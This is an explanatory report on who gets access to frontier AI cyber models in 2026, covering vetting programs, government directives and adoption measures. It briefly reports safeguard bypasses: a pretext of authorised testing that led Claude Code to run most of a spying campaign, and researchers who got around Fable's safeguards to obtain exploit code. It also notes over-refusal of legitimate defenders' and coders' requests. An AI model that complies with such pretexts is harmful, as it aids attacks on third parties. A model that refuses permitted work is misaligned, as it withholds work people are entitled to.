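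After approving users, OpenAI continued to monitor them and to block credential theft, the spread of malware and attacks on other people's systems. From June, it required individuals with access to the most permissive models to turn on stronger account protection, because anyone who stole an approved user's login would bypass the vetting. OpenAI also warned that it might limit access for customers who didn't let it keep their data, or who reached its models through another company's platform, since it would see less of what they were doing.

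In August, OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its wider program for defenders, and divided it into two tiers, Blue and Red. It also introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were still getting frequent refusals from frontier models.

The next model, GPT-6 Cyber, was released on 5 November and wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI gave it the highest rating on its own risk scale and offered it first to a select group of Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI had planned to admit thousands to the program, but at the highest tier it was now choosing institutions too.

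### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving selected partners Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own software and on open-source projects. The 11 outside launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations without naming them. Mosk recounts that it set aside up to $100 million in usage credits and promised $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. IBM announced in May that it had joined.

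On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including providers of power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It looked for organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if breached, and estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got the model. Anthropic didn't publish their names, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those with access.

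That brought the total to about 200. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced tools, so it had reached at most about one in a thousand of them. It said it could not yet open the model to everyone because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had strong and precise enough safeguards.

Anthropic then looked for ways to share the model's findings without giving direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack, while someone who receives only a suggested patch can't. Anthropic therefore began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, its code-scanning product, and planned to put it into other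 companies' security products. It also created a $35 million fund of Claude credits for groups that help secure open-source software.

### Applying in December 2026

Anthropic now takes applications too, through its *Cyber Verification Program*. The company revised the program in October, and all three tiers include Mythos 5.2.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
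| Main uses | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Testing critical systems such as power grids and flight software |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but reviews are running late | None |

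An individual needs a paid Claude plan, a physical identity document and a phone in case Anthropic asks for a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team applicants must provide evidence of their work, such as security certifications or a redacted test report, and confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their testers use. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government.

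Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, but with fewer safeguards for approved work. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse. A hospital that can't let an outside company store its records would need an exemption.

Anthropic lets rejected applicants apply again after seven days but describes no separate appeal. It may also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Applicants can now read most of the criteria, which partly answers RUSI's complaint about accountability, but Anthropic both wrote the criteria and judges any objection.

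### Programs for biology

Biology programs are less open to individuals. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* accepts only organisations. They must have a research purpose that fits their mission, someone responsible for monitoring insider threats, and a way for staff to report misconduct. They must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse, and OpenAI can end their access without a refund. The program covers OpenAI's main models, and organisations that need its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, apply for it separately.

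In late August, Anthropic's Fable models were still blocking professional questions about biology and drug development. Anthropic told researchers in those fields to use its Opus models while it built a program for Mythos with the US government, and said it had enrolled the first participants. Life scientists can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program.

A researcher limited to Opus may not lose much capability on some tasks. On a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Anthropic reports 85.1 percent for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6 percent for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. But an unapproved researcher gets Opus with safeguards on, and the comparison doesn't show how much legitimate work those safeguards block.

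### Checking people or choosing institutions

The case for vetting users and admitting many of them is that small teams also defend systems and that attackers will soon have similar models anyway. OpenAI wrote in April that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasts this approach with that of Anthropic, which chose about 40 organisations to receive access.

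An identity check establishes who someone is, but not what they intend to do. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (Gorsky, 2026), the attackers got Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to carry out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the operation by claiming to be doing authorised defensive tests. A passport check would stop some criminals from trying this, but a government can give its operatives real passports and a registered company.

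Giving institutions access lets a developer protect many people through a few partners. If Google fixes a flaw in its browser, everyone who installs the update benefits without needing access to Mythos. Large institutions also have security staff, as well as a reputation and contracts to lose.

Limiting access to institutions doesn't necessarily mean fewer people can use the model. If 200 institutions each give it to 50 employees, 10,000 people can use it. If one in 5,000 of them misuses it or loses control of an account, there are two dangerous users. An open program that received 10,000 applications, 20 of them from attackers, would also admit two attackers if it caught 90 percent of them. Institutional access is safer only if institutions supervise their staff well, which is why background checks, device controls and limits on users matter.

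Choosing institutions also favours those already large or well connected. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. A company that runs hospital software for a country of five million people would fall far short of the scale Anthropic described in June, even though an attack on it could close every hospital in the country.

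An open application process can still favour established organisations if it requires evidence they already have. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 participants. Eight were banks or other financial firms, and most of the rest were established technology companies. However, OpenAI gave its first grants to more specialised security firms, such as Trail of Bits and Semgrep.

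Honest small teams can be turned away because they don't meet the formal requirements. Anthropic doesn't accept applications for Red Team Access from individuals. Starting a company helps only if the company has its own credential, such as credit for a recently disclosed flaw, or if it has existed for a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent client work. Approval for the company's own systems doesn't cover its clients' systems. Anthropic requires a separate application for each service and doesn't yet accept products whose customers can prompt the model themselves.

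Vague terms also leave applicants unsure what to improve. OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" in April, but in that announcement it only told people who wanted the higher tiers to express interest. Anthropic is now more specific about the evidence it wants, though it warns that this evidence doesn't guarantee approval and that approved users may still get some refusals.

### Small and African defenders

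Project Glasswing initially left out independent researchers, who look for flaws in companies' software, often for a bounty paid by the company. Mosk counts about 7,200 outside individuals and teams credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. The researchers had to keep using public models while the companies whose code they searched had Mythos, and many switched to searching other companies' code.

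Since October, they have been able to apply for Defense Access, which lets them confirm that a flaw is real but not develop exploits. That is a large improvement for someone who earns bounties, although some companies pay more for a report that includes a working exploit. Cost may still be a barrier, because Anthropic's free plan doesn't qualify and subscribers to the $20 plan pay extra for each use of Mythos.

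Open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers, can apply too. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that OpenAI's restrictions protect companies that can afford compliance, while maintainers of the software those companies depend on must deal with the flaws that automated tools find. The AI companies' grants and free scans only partly address this problem. OpenAI had given free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects by April, and Anthropic has its credit fund. But Anthropic says the main bottleneck is now checking and repairing flaws, not finding them. Model credits provide only part of the time a volunteer needs to deal with 50 accurate reports.

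African institutions face more obstacles. In a paper presented at a conference in Addis Ababa in June 2026, Gorsky argued that Africa lacked access to the most capable cyber model and that no decision by an African government could change that. Gorsky found no African government, operator or university among Glasswing's members.

That finding covers only the members whose names were public. Anthropic had not named the 40 organisations it added in April or the 150 it added in June, so these could have included African institutions. The paper also dates Glasswing to autumn 2025, about half a year too early. Its broader point is still plausible, because every launch partner was American and Anthropic favoured companies whose software is used around the world.

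Prospects for African institutions worsened at first. After a US order interrupted access in June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to an initial group of approved American organisations, according to HLTH (2026). *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, reports that Mythos 5.1 was still limited to American organisations in September.

The October rules have no such limit, so a Kenyan bank or a Nigerian researcher can now apply. But Anthropic's country list still applies, and in mid-2026 it left out nine African countries, including Ethiopia. The rules also don't show how many African applicants Anthropic has approved.

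Gorsky describes two other barriers that permission would not remove. The first is a shortage of people who can use the tools. Nigeria had 8,352 cybersecurity professionals in 2023, or about one for every 28,000 people, compared with one for every 700 in the United States. The second is that Huawei, which Anthropic's ownership rule excludes, built an estimated 70 percent of Africa's 4G networks. An African operator with Mythos might find a flaw in its Huawei equipment, but it would have to rely on Huawei, which could not use Mythos, to fix the flaw.

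Gorsky recommends joining international networks that share threat information, adopting European safety rules and negotiating with the developers. Security products that run Mythos in the background could help sooner, since a bank would only need to buy one. But Gorsky warns that imported tools often fit African conditions poorly because developers train them on fraud patterns and languages from elsewhere.

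### Whether developers profit from exclusion

Developers may also restrict a model because exclusivity is valuable. A security company with access to the best model can sell a better product than its competitors, and the developer may sell a competing product itself. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models how a developer could use this to gain an advantage over companies that build on its models. Two quantities determine the gain:

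tier gap = (restricted model's score − public model's score) ÷ restricted model's score

share excluded = paying customers without access ÷ all paying customers

Besanson shows that the developer gains more from exclusion as the quality gap between the restricted and public models widens, or as more people are denied the restricted model, provided the other quantity is above zero. If the public model is just as good, or if everyone has the restricted one, the developer has no exclusive access to sell.

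For example, suppose a developer sells a security scanner that runs on its restricted model, and a scan is worth $1,000 to a customer. Its 100 competitors also sell scanners, but 95 of them have to use the public model, which finds 30 percent fewer flaws, so their scans are worth $700. Each customer compares the developer's scanner with that of one competitor chosen at random. If the competitor lacks access, the developer can charge $300 more for its scan. If the competitor has access, competition removes that premium. On average, the developer earns an extra

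$1,000 × 0.30 × 0.95 = $285 per scan

If it admitted half its competitors, the premium would fall to $150. If it kept 95 percent of them out but improvements to the public model narrowed the gap to 10 percent, the premium would be $95.

Exclusion also costs the developer sales of the model itself. If each of the 95 excluded companies would have generated $3,000 a year in API profit, the developer gives up $285,000 a year. It would have to sell more than 1,000 scans a year to profit from excluding them. The temptation to exclude companies is therefore greatest for a developer whose own security product has many customers.

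For Glasswing in April, Besanson estimates a tier gap of 0.25 to 0.40 and an excluded share of 0.95. The excluded share looks too low. With about 12 partners and more than 300,000 business customers, Anthropic was excluding over 99.99 percent of them. Even after it admitted about 200 organisations, the share was 99.93 percent. It would be more informative to count only companies that sell security products, because a bakery that uses Claude for its emails doesn't compete with them.

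The developers mainly reply that a dangerous model needs restrictions whether or not those restrictions are profitable. Besanson accepts that a closed release can leave society better off when the AI model could harm outsiders. His economic model shows only that a developer has a profit motive to restrict access, which a company with good safety reasons would also have. It also assumes a single developer. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, which would limit how long it could profit from being the only supplier.

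Anthropic charges the same for Mythos 5.2 as for Fable 5.2, $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so it isn't earning a premium directly from approved users. GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 per million tokens read and $100 per million written, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*. That is 2.5 times the price of GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference may reflect what security companies will pay, higher running costs or both.

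Anthropic's treatment of competing products is better evidence of whether it restricts access for safety. In August, its own Claude Security was already running on Mythos 5, while the company described its partners' versions as coming soon. In the theoretical model, this kind of head start is a risk. Since October, other companies have been able to apply to sell defensive products that hide the underlying AI model from customers, and Anthropic aims to answer applications in about a week. The safety explanation will be more convincing if Anthropic approves those products on the same terms as its own. Safety will no longer be a good reason to refuse them once other developers have released equally capable models to everyone.

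## When a government decides who gets access

Developers decided who could use new frontier models until June 2026, when the US government began to influence those decisions. It first invited companies to show it their strongest models early. Ten days later, it issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Donald Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies had 60 days to design a framework for reviewing these models. Under this framework, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other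 "trusted partners" get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

The preview is voluntary, and the order expressly gives agencies no authority to require a licence or permit before a release. To widen access, the order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The length of the preview was a compromise. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed a signing planned for 21 May over fears for American competitiveness, then cut the review from 90 days to 30. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, estimated in January that China was about six months behind. By that estimate, a 90-day wait could have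 used up half of an American developer's lead, while a 30-day wait would use up a sixth. The loss is smaller if the developer would have spent those weeks on its own tests anyway.

### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like the later 5.2 versions, they shared one underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards and only selected partners could use Mythos. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

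The government learned of their report, and on the afternoon of 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

Anthropic checked its customers' locations but not their citizenship. A Canadian in Boston can have the same kind of address, phone number and bank card as an American neighbour. The company had no reliable way to tell them apart, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online, so customers who lost the newest model could still use an older one.

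Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to approved organisations and their foreign employees. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which ended the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over Mythos access for its foreign partners.

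The two sides disagree about how dangerous the flaw was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's position as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to either fix it or withdraw the model, which would make the directive a last resort.

Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It said every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, attackers could get elsewhere whatever the suspension denied them.

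Anthropic's claim is specific enough for others to check, although the company was judging its own product. The government has not published its evidence. Still, three days after the launch, officials couldn't rule out that the same method would unlock something worse. That uncertainty is a better argument for a pause of a few days than for one of 18 days.

Politics may also have played a part. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. Other agencies also did not formally review the decision. The official in charge of export controls told a House committee that the law didn't require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

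The episode had a lasting downside for ordinary users. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often from people writing and debugging code.

### What the power rests on

The US Commerce Department normally publishes rules on which goods and technologies need an export licence. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

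The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a regulation that allows Commerce to require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

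It is unclear whether using a model from abroad counts as an export. When someone in Paris asks Fable a question, the answer crosses the border but the model's weights stay on the server. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests members thought existing law did not cover it.

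The government could reply that access makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation to reverse engineering. A programmer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the finished software, but the rules don't treat giving that software to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, that the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which could include a model's instructions for a cyberattack. But that would justify controlling dangerous answers, and the directive also blocked harmless requests, such as a Canadian nurse asking for help with a spreadsheet. The rule on military intelligence is also too narrow to justify the directive, because it concerns a few countries and the directive applied to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown thinks the models'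 reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but calls the directive's worldwide reach unprecedented.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may no longer need to settle the question. Even a legally weak directive can work, because a company has to obey it while the case proceeds, and a new model may lose much of its commercial value in the meantime.

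### GPT-5.6 and the choice of partners

OpenAI limited its next release at the government's request, without being ordered to. On 26 June, it announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that only a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government, would get the GPT‑5.6 models at first. OpenAI accepted the limit as the fastest route to a general release, but objected to making this the normal process because it kept tools from users, defenders and partners abroad.

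TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told staff the administration would approve customers case by case. Officials reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the models.

The limit also covered GPT-5.6 Luna, the small model that free ChatGPT users now get. A restriction prompted by the hacking abilities of frontier models therefore briefly delayed an improvement for those users.

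In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the White House had begun to choose which companies got early access. One of its anonymous sources said future releases to partners would need explicit government approval. Another person said Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws, would decide which companies qualified. That would go beyond the June order, which assigns the clearinghouse to find flaws and coordinate repairs, not to select customers.

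A White House official denied that the government approves releases and told CNBC that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts could be partly true, because a company may be legally free to choose its own partners but reluctant to include one that officials oppose, particularly after what happened to Anthropic.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline and briefed companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It exempts open-weight models, although officials told the companies that it might cover them later, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

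The White House decided to give the details of its framework for testing AI models only to participating companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House still had not published the framework.

Critics argue that this favours large companies. Semafor reported concerns that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer for review because they didn't know enough about it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the officials largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published.

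The review itself will affect only a handful of small developers, because few of them build closed models at the frontier. Small companies have more to lose as customers. Suppose two security firms compete for a hospital's business, and one gets a new model a month before the other. The second firm can't find out how to qualify. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described trusted-partner status as perhaps one of the hottest tickets in corporate America.

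Some secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its test, developers could train models to score below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worried it most. But the government could keep the test secret and still publish who can become a partner, how long a decision takes and how to appeal.

In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommended that the standards agency NIST publish criteria for partners based on what they do. It also proposed that federally funded research centres check the classified assessments, because the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money.

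The order in which governments test models has also become a diplomatic issue. A request in September called for US review to come before tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's launch. If it had to wait for a 30-day American preview to end, it would have less time to find problems before release, unless the developer delayed the launch. Testing at the same time would avoid this problem. The two governments have already worked together, publishing a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July.

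### The European Union's published powers

The EU also claims a right to examine models, but its rules are public. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a general-purpose model and bring in independent experts to help. Another article lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

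| | US preview | US export control letter | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer refuse? | Yes | No, but it can sue | Not without risking a fine |
| Who decides which models it applies to? | The NSA's director | The Commerce Department | The AI Office and the Commission |
| Are the criteria public? | No | No | Yes |
| Immediate effect on users | Other partners may wait up to 30 days | Foreigners can lose access at once | None from an evaluation alone |

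Public rules let a developer prepare for a review and challenge a decision that departs from them, but they don't ensure a good review. RUSI points out that the EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it, and that companies are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it also regulates them. The American preview may get earlier and fuller cooperation because it is confidential and carries no fines.

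### RUSI's three objections

RUSI accepts that frontier models deserve some security attention, and there is good evidence for that. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, up from almost none of it 18 months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65. But RUSI expects access decisions made without public standards to lead to fragmentation, exclusion and capture.

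Fragmentation means every company and government sets its own terms. The events of June fit this description well. The government ordered one company to cut off foreigners' access and asked another to limit a launch, using different procedures for models with related risks.

The evidence for exclusion is more mixed. Foreigners got Fable 5 back on the same day as Americans, but American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, so security teams elsewhere lacked a tool that their American counterparts could use.

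RUSI's concern about capture is that governments could gain control over what companies sell. The term more commonly refers to companies controlling their regulators. A developer that negotiates alone has little leverage and may also want government contracts. After the directive, Anthropic promised officials earlier access, dedicated staff and a significant amount of computing power. These promises are consistent with capture, but Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and had publicly supported a power to block unsafe models. It wanted a law with a transparent process, which would also address much of RUSI's concern.

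### How other countries responded

French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. In *The Anthropic episode*, the legal scholar Christakis argues that the directive should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The directive's terms support this view, since they singled out no region and even covered Anthropic's own staff. But a government planning its defences has to prepare for an accidental cut-off as well as a hostile one.

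One response is to build a national model. A British group that includes BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for the country's first "fully sovereign" frontier model. The European Commission proposed new support for computing infrastructure and European open-source tools. RUSI also mentions regional projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT in February, before the directive, so not all of these efforts are reactions to it.

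Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that building sovereign AI is only partly feasible for all but a handful of countries. Two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems, and the cost of training the leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, if a country matched today's leaders and then kept its budget flat, in three years it would be spending between an eighth and a forty-third of the cost of training a leading model.

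Control over how models run is easier to achieve, because a country can keep an open-weight model on its own computers, under its own laws. But relying on open-weight models would leave a gap in cyber defence. In the joint British and American assessment, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. In 41 tests of exploiting browser flaws, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target program. The best closed models did so in about 20 of them.

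The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference than the tests showed. Approved defenders, who face fewer safeguards, would see more of it. China could also stop its companies from publishing future models.

Countries can instead negotiate for guaranteed access. A contract with the developer would not be enough, because Anthropic was legally required to comply with the directive. The guarantee would have to come from the US government, and other countries might not trust it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States let everyone use GPS but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and even its European allies spent heavily to build their own system, Galileo.

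Small countries also have little to bargain with. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to give the administration second thoughts. The best argument for a guarantee may be American self-interest. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* explains that overly strict controls cut the sales that pay for the next generation of technology and encourage other countries to develop alternatives.

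Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend investing in skilled people and basic security, which countries can do without anyone's permission. The AI-run attacks seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. A hospital that fixes these will be safer even if it loses access to the best model.

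## Measuring who uses AI across countries and incomes

Price lists and country lists show who may use a model. Counting the people who use one is harder because each company sees only part of the world's use. Microsoft estimates how many people in each country use any AI product, while Anthropic and OpenAI count activity on their own products. In 2026, Microsoft reported that the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries was widening, and OpenAI reported that it was closing. The reports differ mostly because the companies count different things.

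### Microsoft's diffusion rate

The AI diffusion rate is the estimated share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft estimates it from telemetry, the anonymised usage data that its software sends back, and adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices and operating systems.

Those adjustments matter most where people go online by phone, because Windows runs mainly on PCs. Suppose half of a country's people are online, only a fifth of those have a PC, and 30 percent of PC users use AI. If people with only a phone use it equally often, the national rate is 15 percent. If they use it half as often, the rate is

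0.5 × (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 15%) = 9%

An error in the assumption about phones could therefore change a poor country's figure by several points, but would barely change the figure for a country where most people have a PC. The rate also counts every user equally, whether they asked a free chatbot one question or ran agents all day on a $500 plan.

Microsoft released its AI adoption figures for the second quarter of 2026 on 21 September, covering 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reports a world adoption rate of 18.8 percent, up from 17.8 percent in the first quarter. The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate at 73.3 percent, followed by Singapore at 64.3 percent. Thailand's rate was 13.4 percent.

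The United States ranked 21st in AI adoption, with 33.0 percent of working-age people using it, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The report's figure for the United Arab Emirates, 70.1 percent, is from the first quarter, so it is probably out of date.

### Anthropic's usage index

Anthropic compares countries by how much they use Claude. Its AI Usage Index (AUI) is

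AUI = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of the working-age population

A country with 2 percent of the world's working-age people and 1 percent of Claude conversations has an AUI of 0.5. In September 2025, Anthropic reported an AUI of 4.6 for Singapore, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Claude use per working-age person was therefore about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. Anthropic has since updated the index, most recently in June 2026, so current values may differ.

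For the edition published in January, Anthropic (2026) took a random sample of one million conversations from a week in November 2025. The sample combines free, Pro and Max accounts, so a low AUI could mean that few people in a country use Claude or that most users there have a free plan with tight limits. The AUI also counts conversations rather than people, so one enthusiast can count as much as 50 occasional users.

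The AUI also reflects what people use Claude for. About a third of the conversations involved computing and mathematics, mostly coding, so a country with many programmers will score higher than one where people mainly want a general chatbot. Because the index is a ratio of shares, it would not change if Claude use doubled everywhere.

Across countries, Anthropic found that a 1 percent higher GDP per person went with a 0.7 percent higher AUI. For larger differences, the relationship is

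ratio of use = (ratio of incomes)^0.7

Under the formula, a country twice as rich as another would have about 62 percent more use per person. The United States, with 78 times Nigeria's income per person, would have about 21 times its use per person. Anthropic suggests that richer countries use Claude more because they have better internet connections and more office and professional work. The formula describes a correlation, so it doesn't show how much use would rise if a country became richer.

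### OpenAI's Signals

In February, OpenAI (2026) launched Signals, a public dataset on how people use ChatGPT on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use because they leave out company accounts and Codex. The main country comparison ranks countries by messages sent per person and excludes places where OpenAI doesn't operate or has too little data.

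The sample also leaves out under-18s and people who don't let OpenAI train on their messages, according to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*. OpenAI works out locations from internet addresses, so someone in Shanghai who connects through a server in Tokyo may count as a user in Japan. OpenAI also adds small random errors to the published statistics to protect users' privacy.

Signals excludes company accounts, which could make ChatGPT use in rich countries seem to grow more slowly than it does. If a bank in London moves 10,000 employees from personal accounts to ChatGPT Enterprise, their work messages disappear from Signals even if they use ChatGPT more than before. This probably happens more often in countries with many large companies that buy software for their staff.

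### Whether the gap is widening or closing

Microsoft divides the world into the Global North, meaning rich industrialised countries, and the Global South, which includes most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia. The figures for 2025 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and its first-quarter report, and the latest figures come from RYT9. The last column is the North's rate divided by the South's.

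| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap grew by 2.8 points, but the ratio hardly changed. Over the whole period, the rate rose by 26 percent in the North and 24 percent in the South. If the South's rate had also risen by 26 percent, it would have reached 16.5 percent, and the gap would still have widened to 12.3 points. Most of the widening therefore came from the two regions growing at similar rates from different starting points.

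To narrow the gap in points, the South has to grow much faster than the North:

South's growth rate > North's growth rate × (North's rate ÷ South's rate)

In the second quarter of 2026, the rate of AI use grew by about 5.2 percent in the South and 4.7 percent in the North, a difference that could be due to rounding. The South's rate would have needed to grow by 8.4 percent to keep the gap in percentage points from widening.

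The South looks better when the same figures are converted to counts of people. The world average implies that about a fifth of working-age people live in the North. More than two-thirds of the world's AI users are therefore in the South, as are about two-thirds of the users added since early 2025. These counts would matter most to an AI company looking for customers, while the rates are more useful to a government that wants to know whether its citizens are as likely to use AI as people elsewhere.

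The percentage-point gap between North and South may eventually shrink on its own, because growth in the North has to slow as fewer people there remain to adopt AI. But that could take a long time. At its average pace since early 2025, the South would need almost two and a half more years just to reach the North's early-2025 rate.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* measures growth since July 2023 instead, and finds that the number of weekly users grew fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia. However, the gap between two countries can widen even when the one with fewer users grows by a larger percentage. If one country goes from 2 users per hundred people to 6 while another goes from 30 to 40, the first country's rate triples and the second's rises by a third, but the gap widens from 28 users per hundred people to 34.

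In August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) went further and said that the adoption gap was closing. Its evidence was that Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose furthest between the first and second quarters in a ranking of 144 countries by ChatGPT messages per person.

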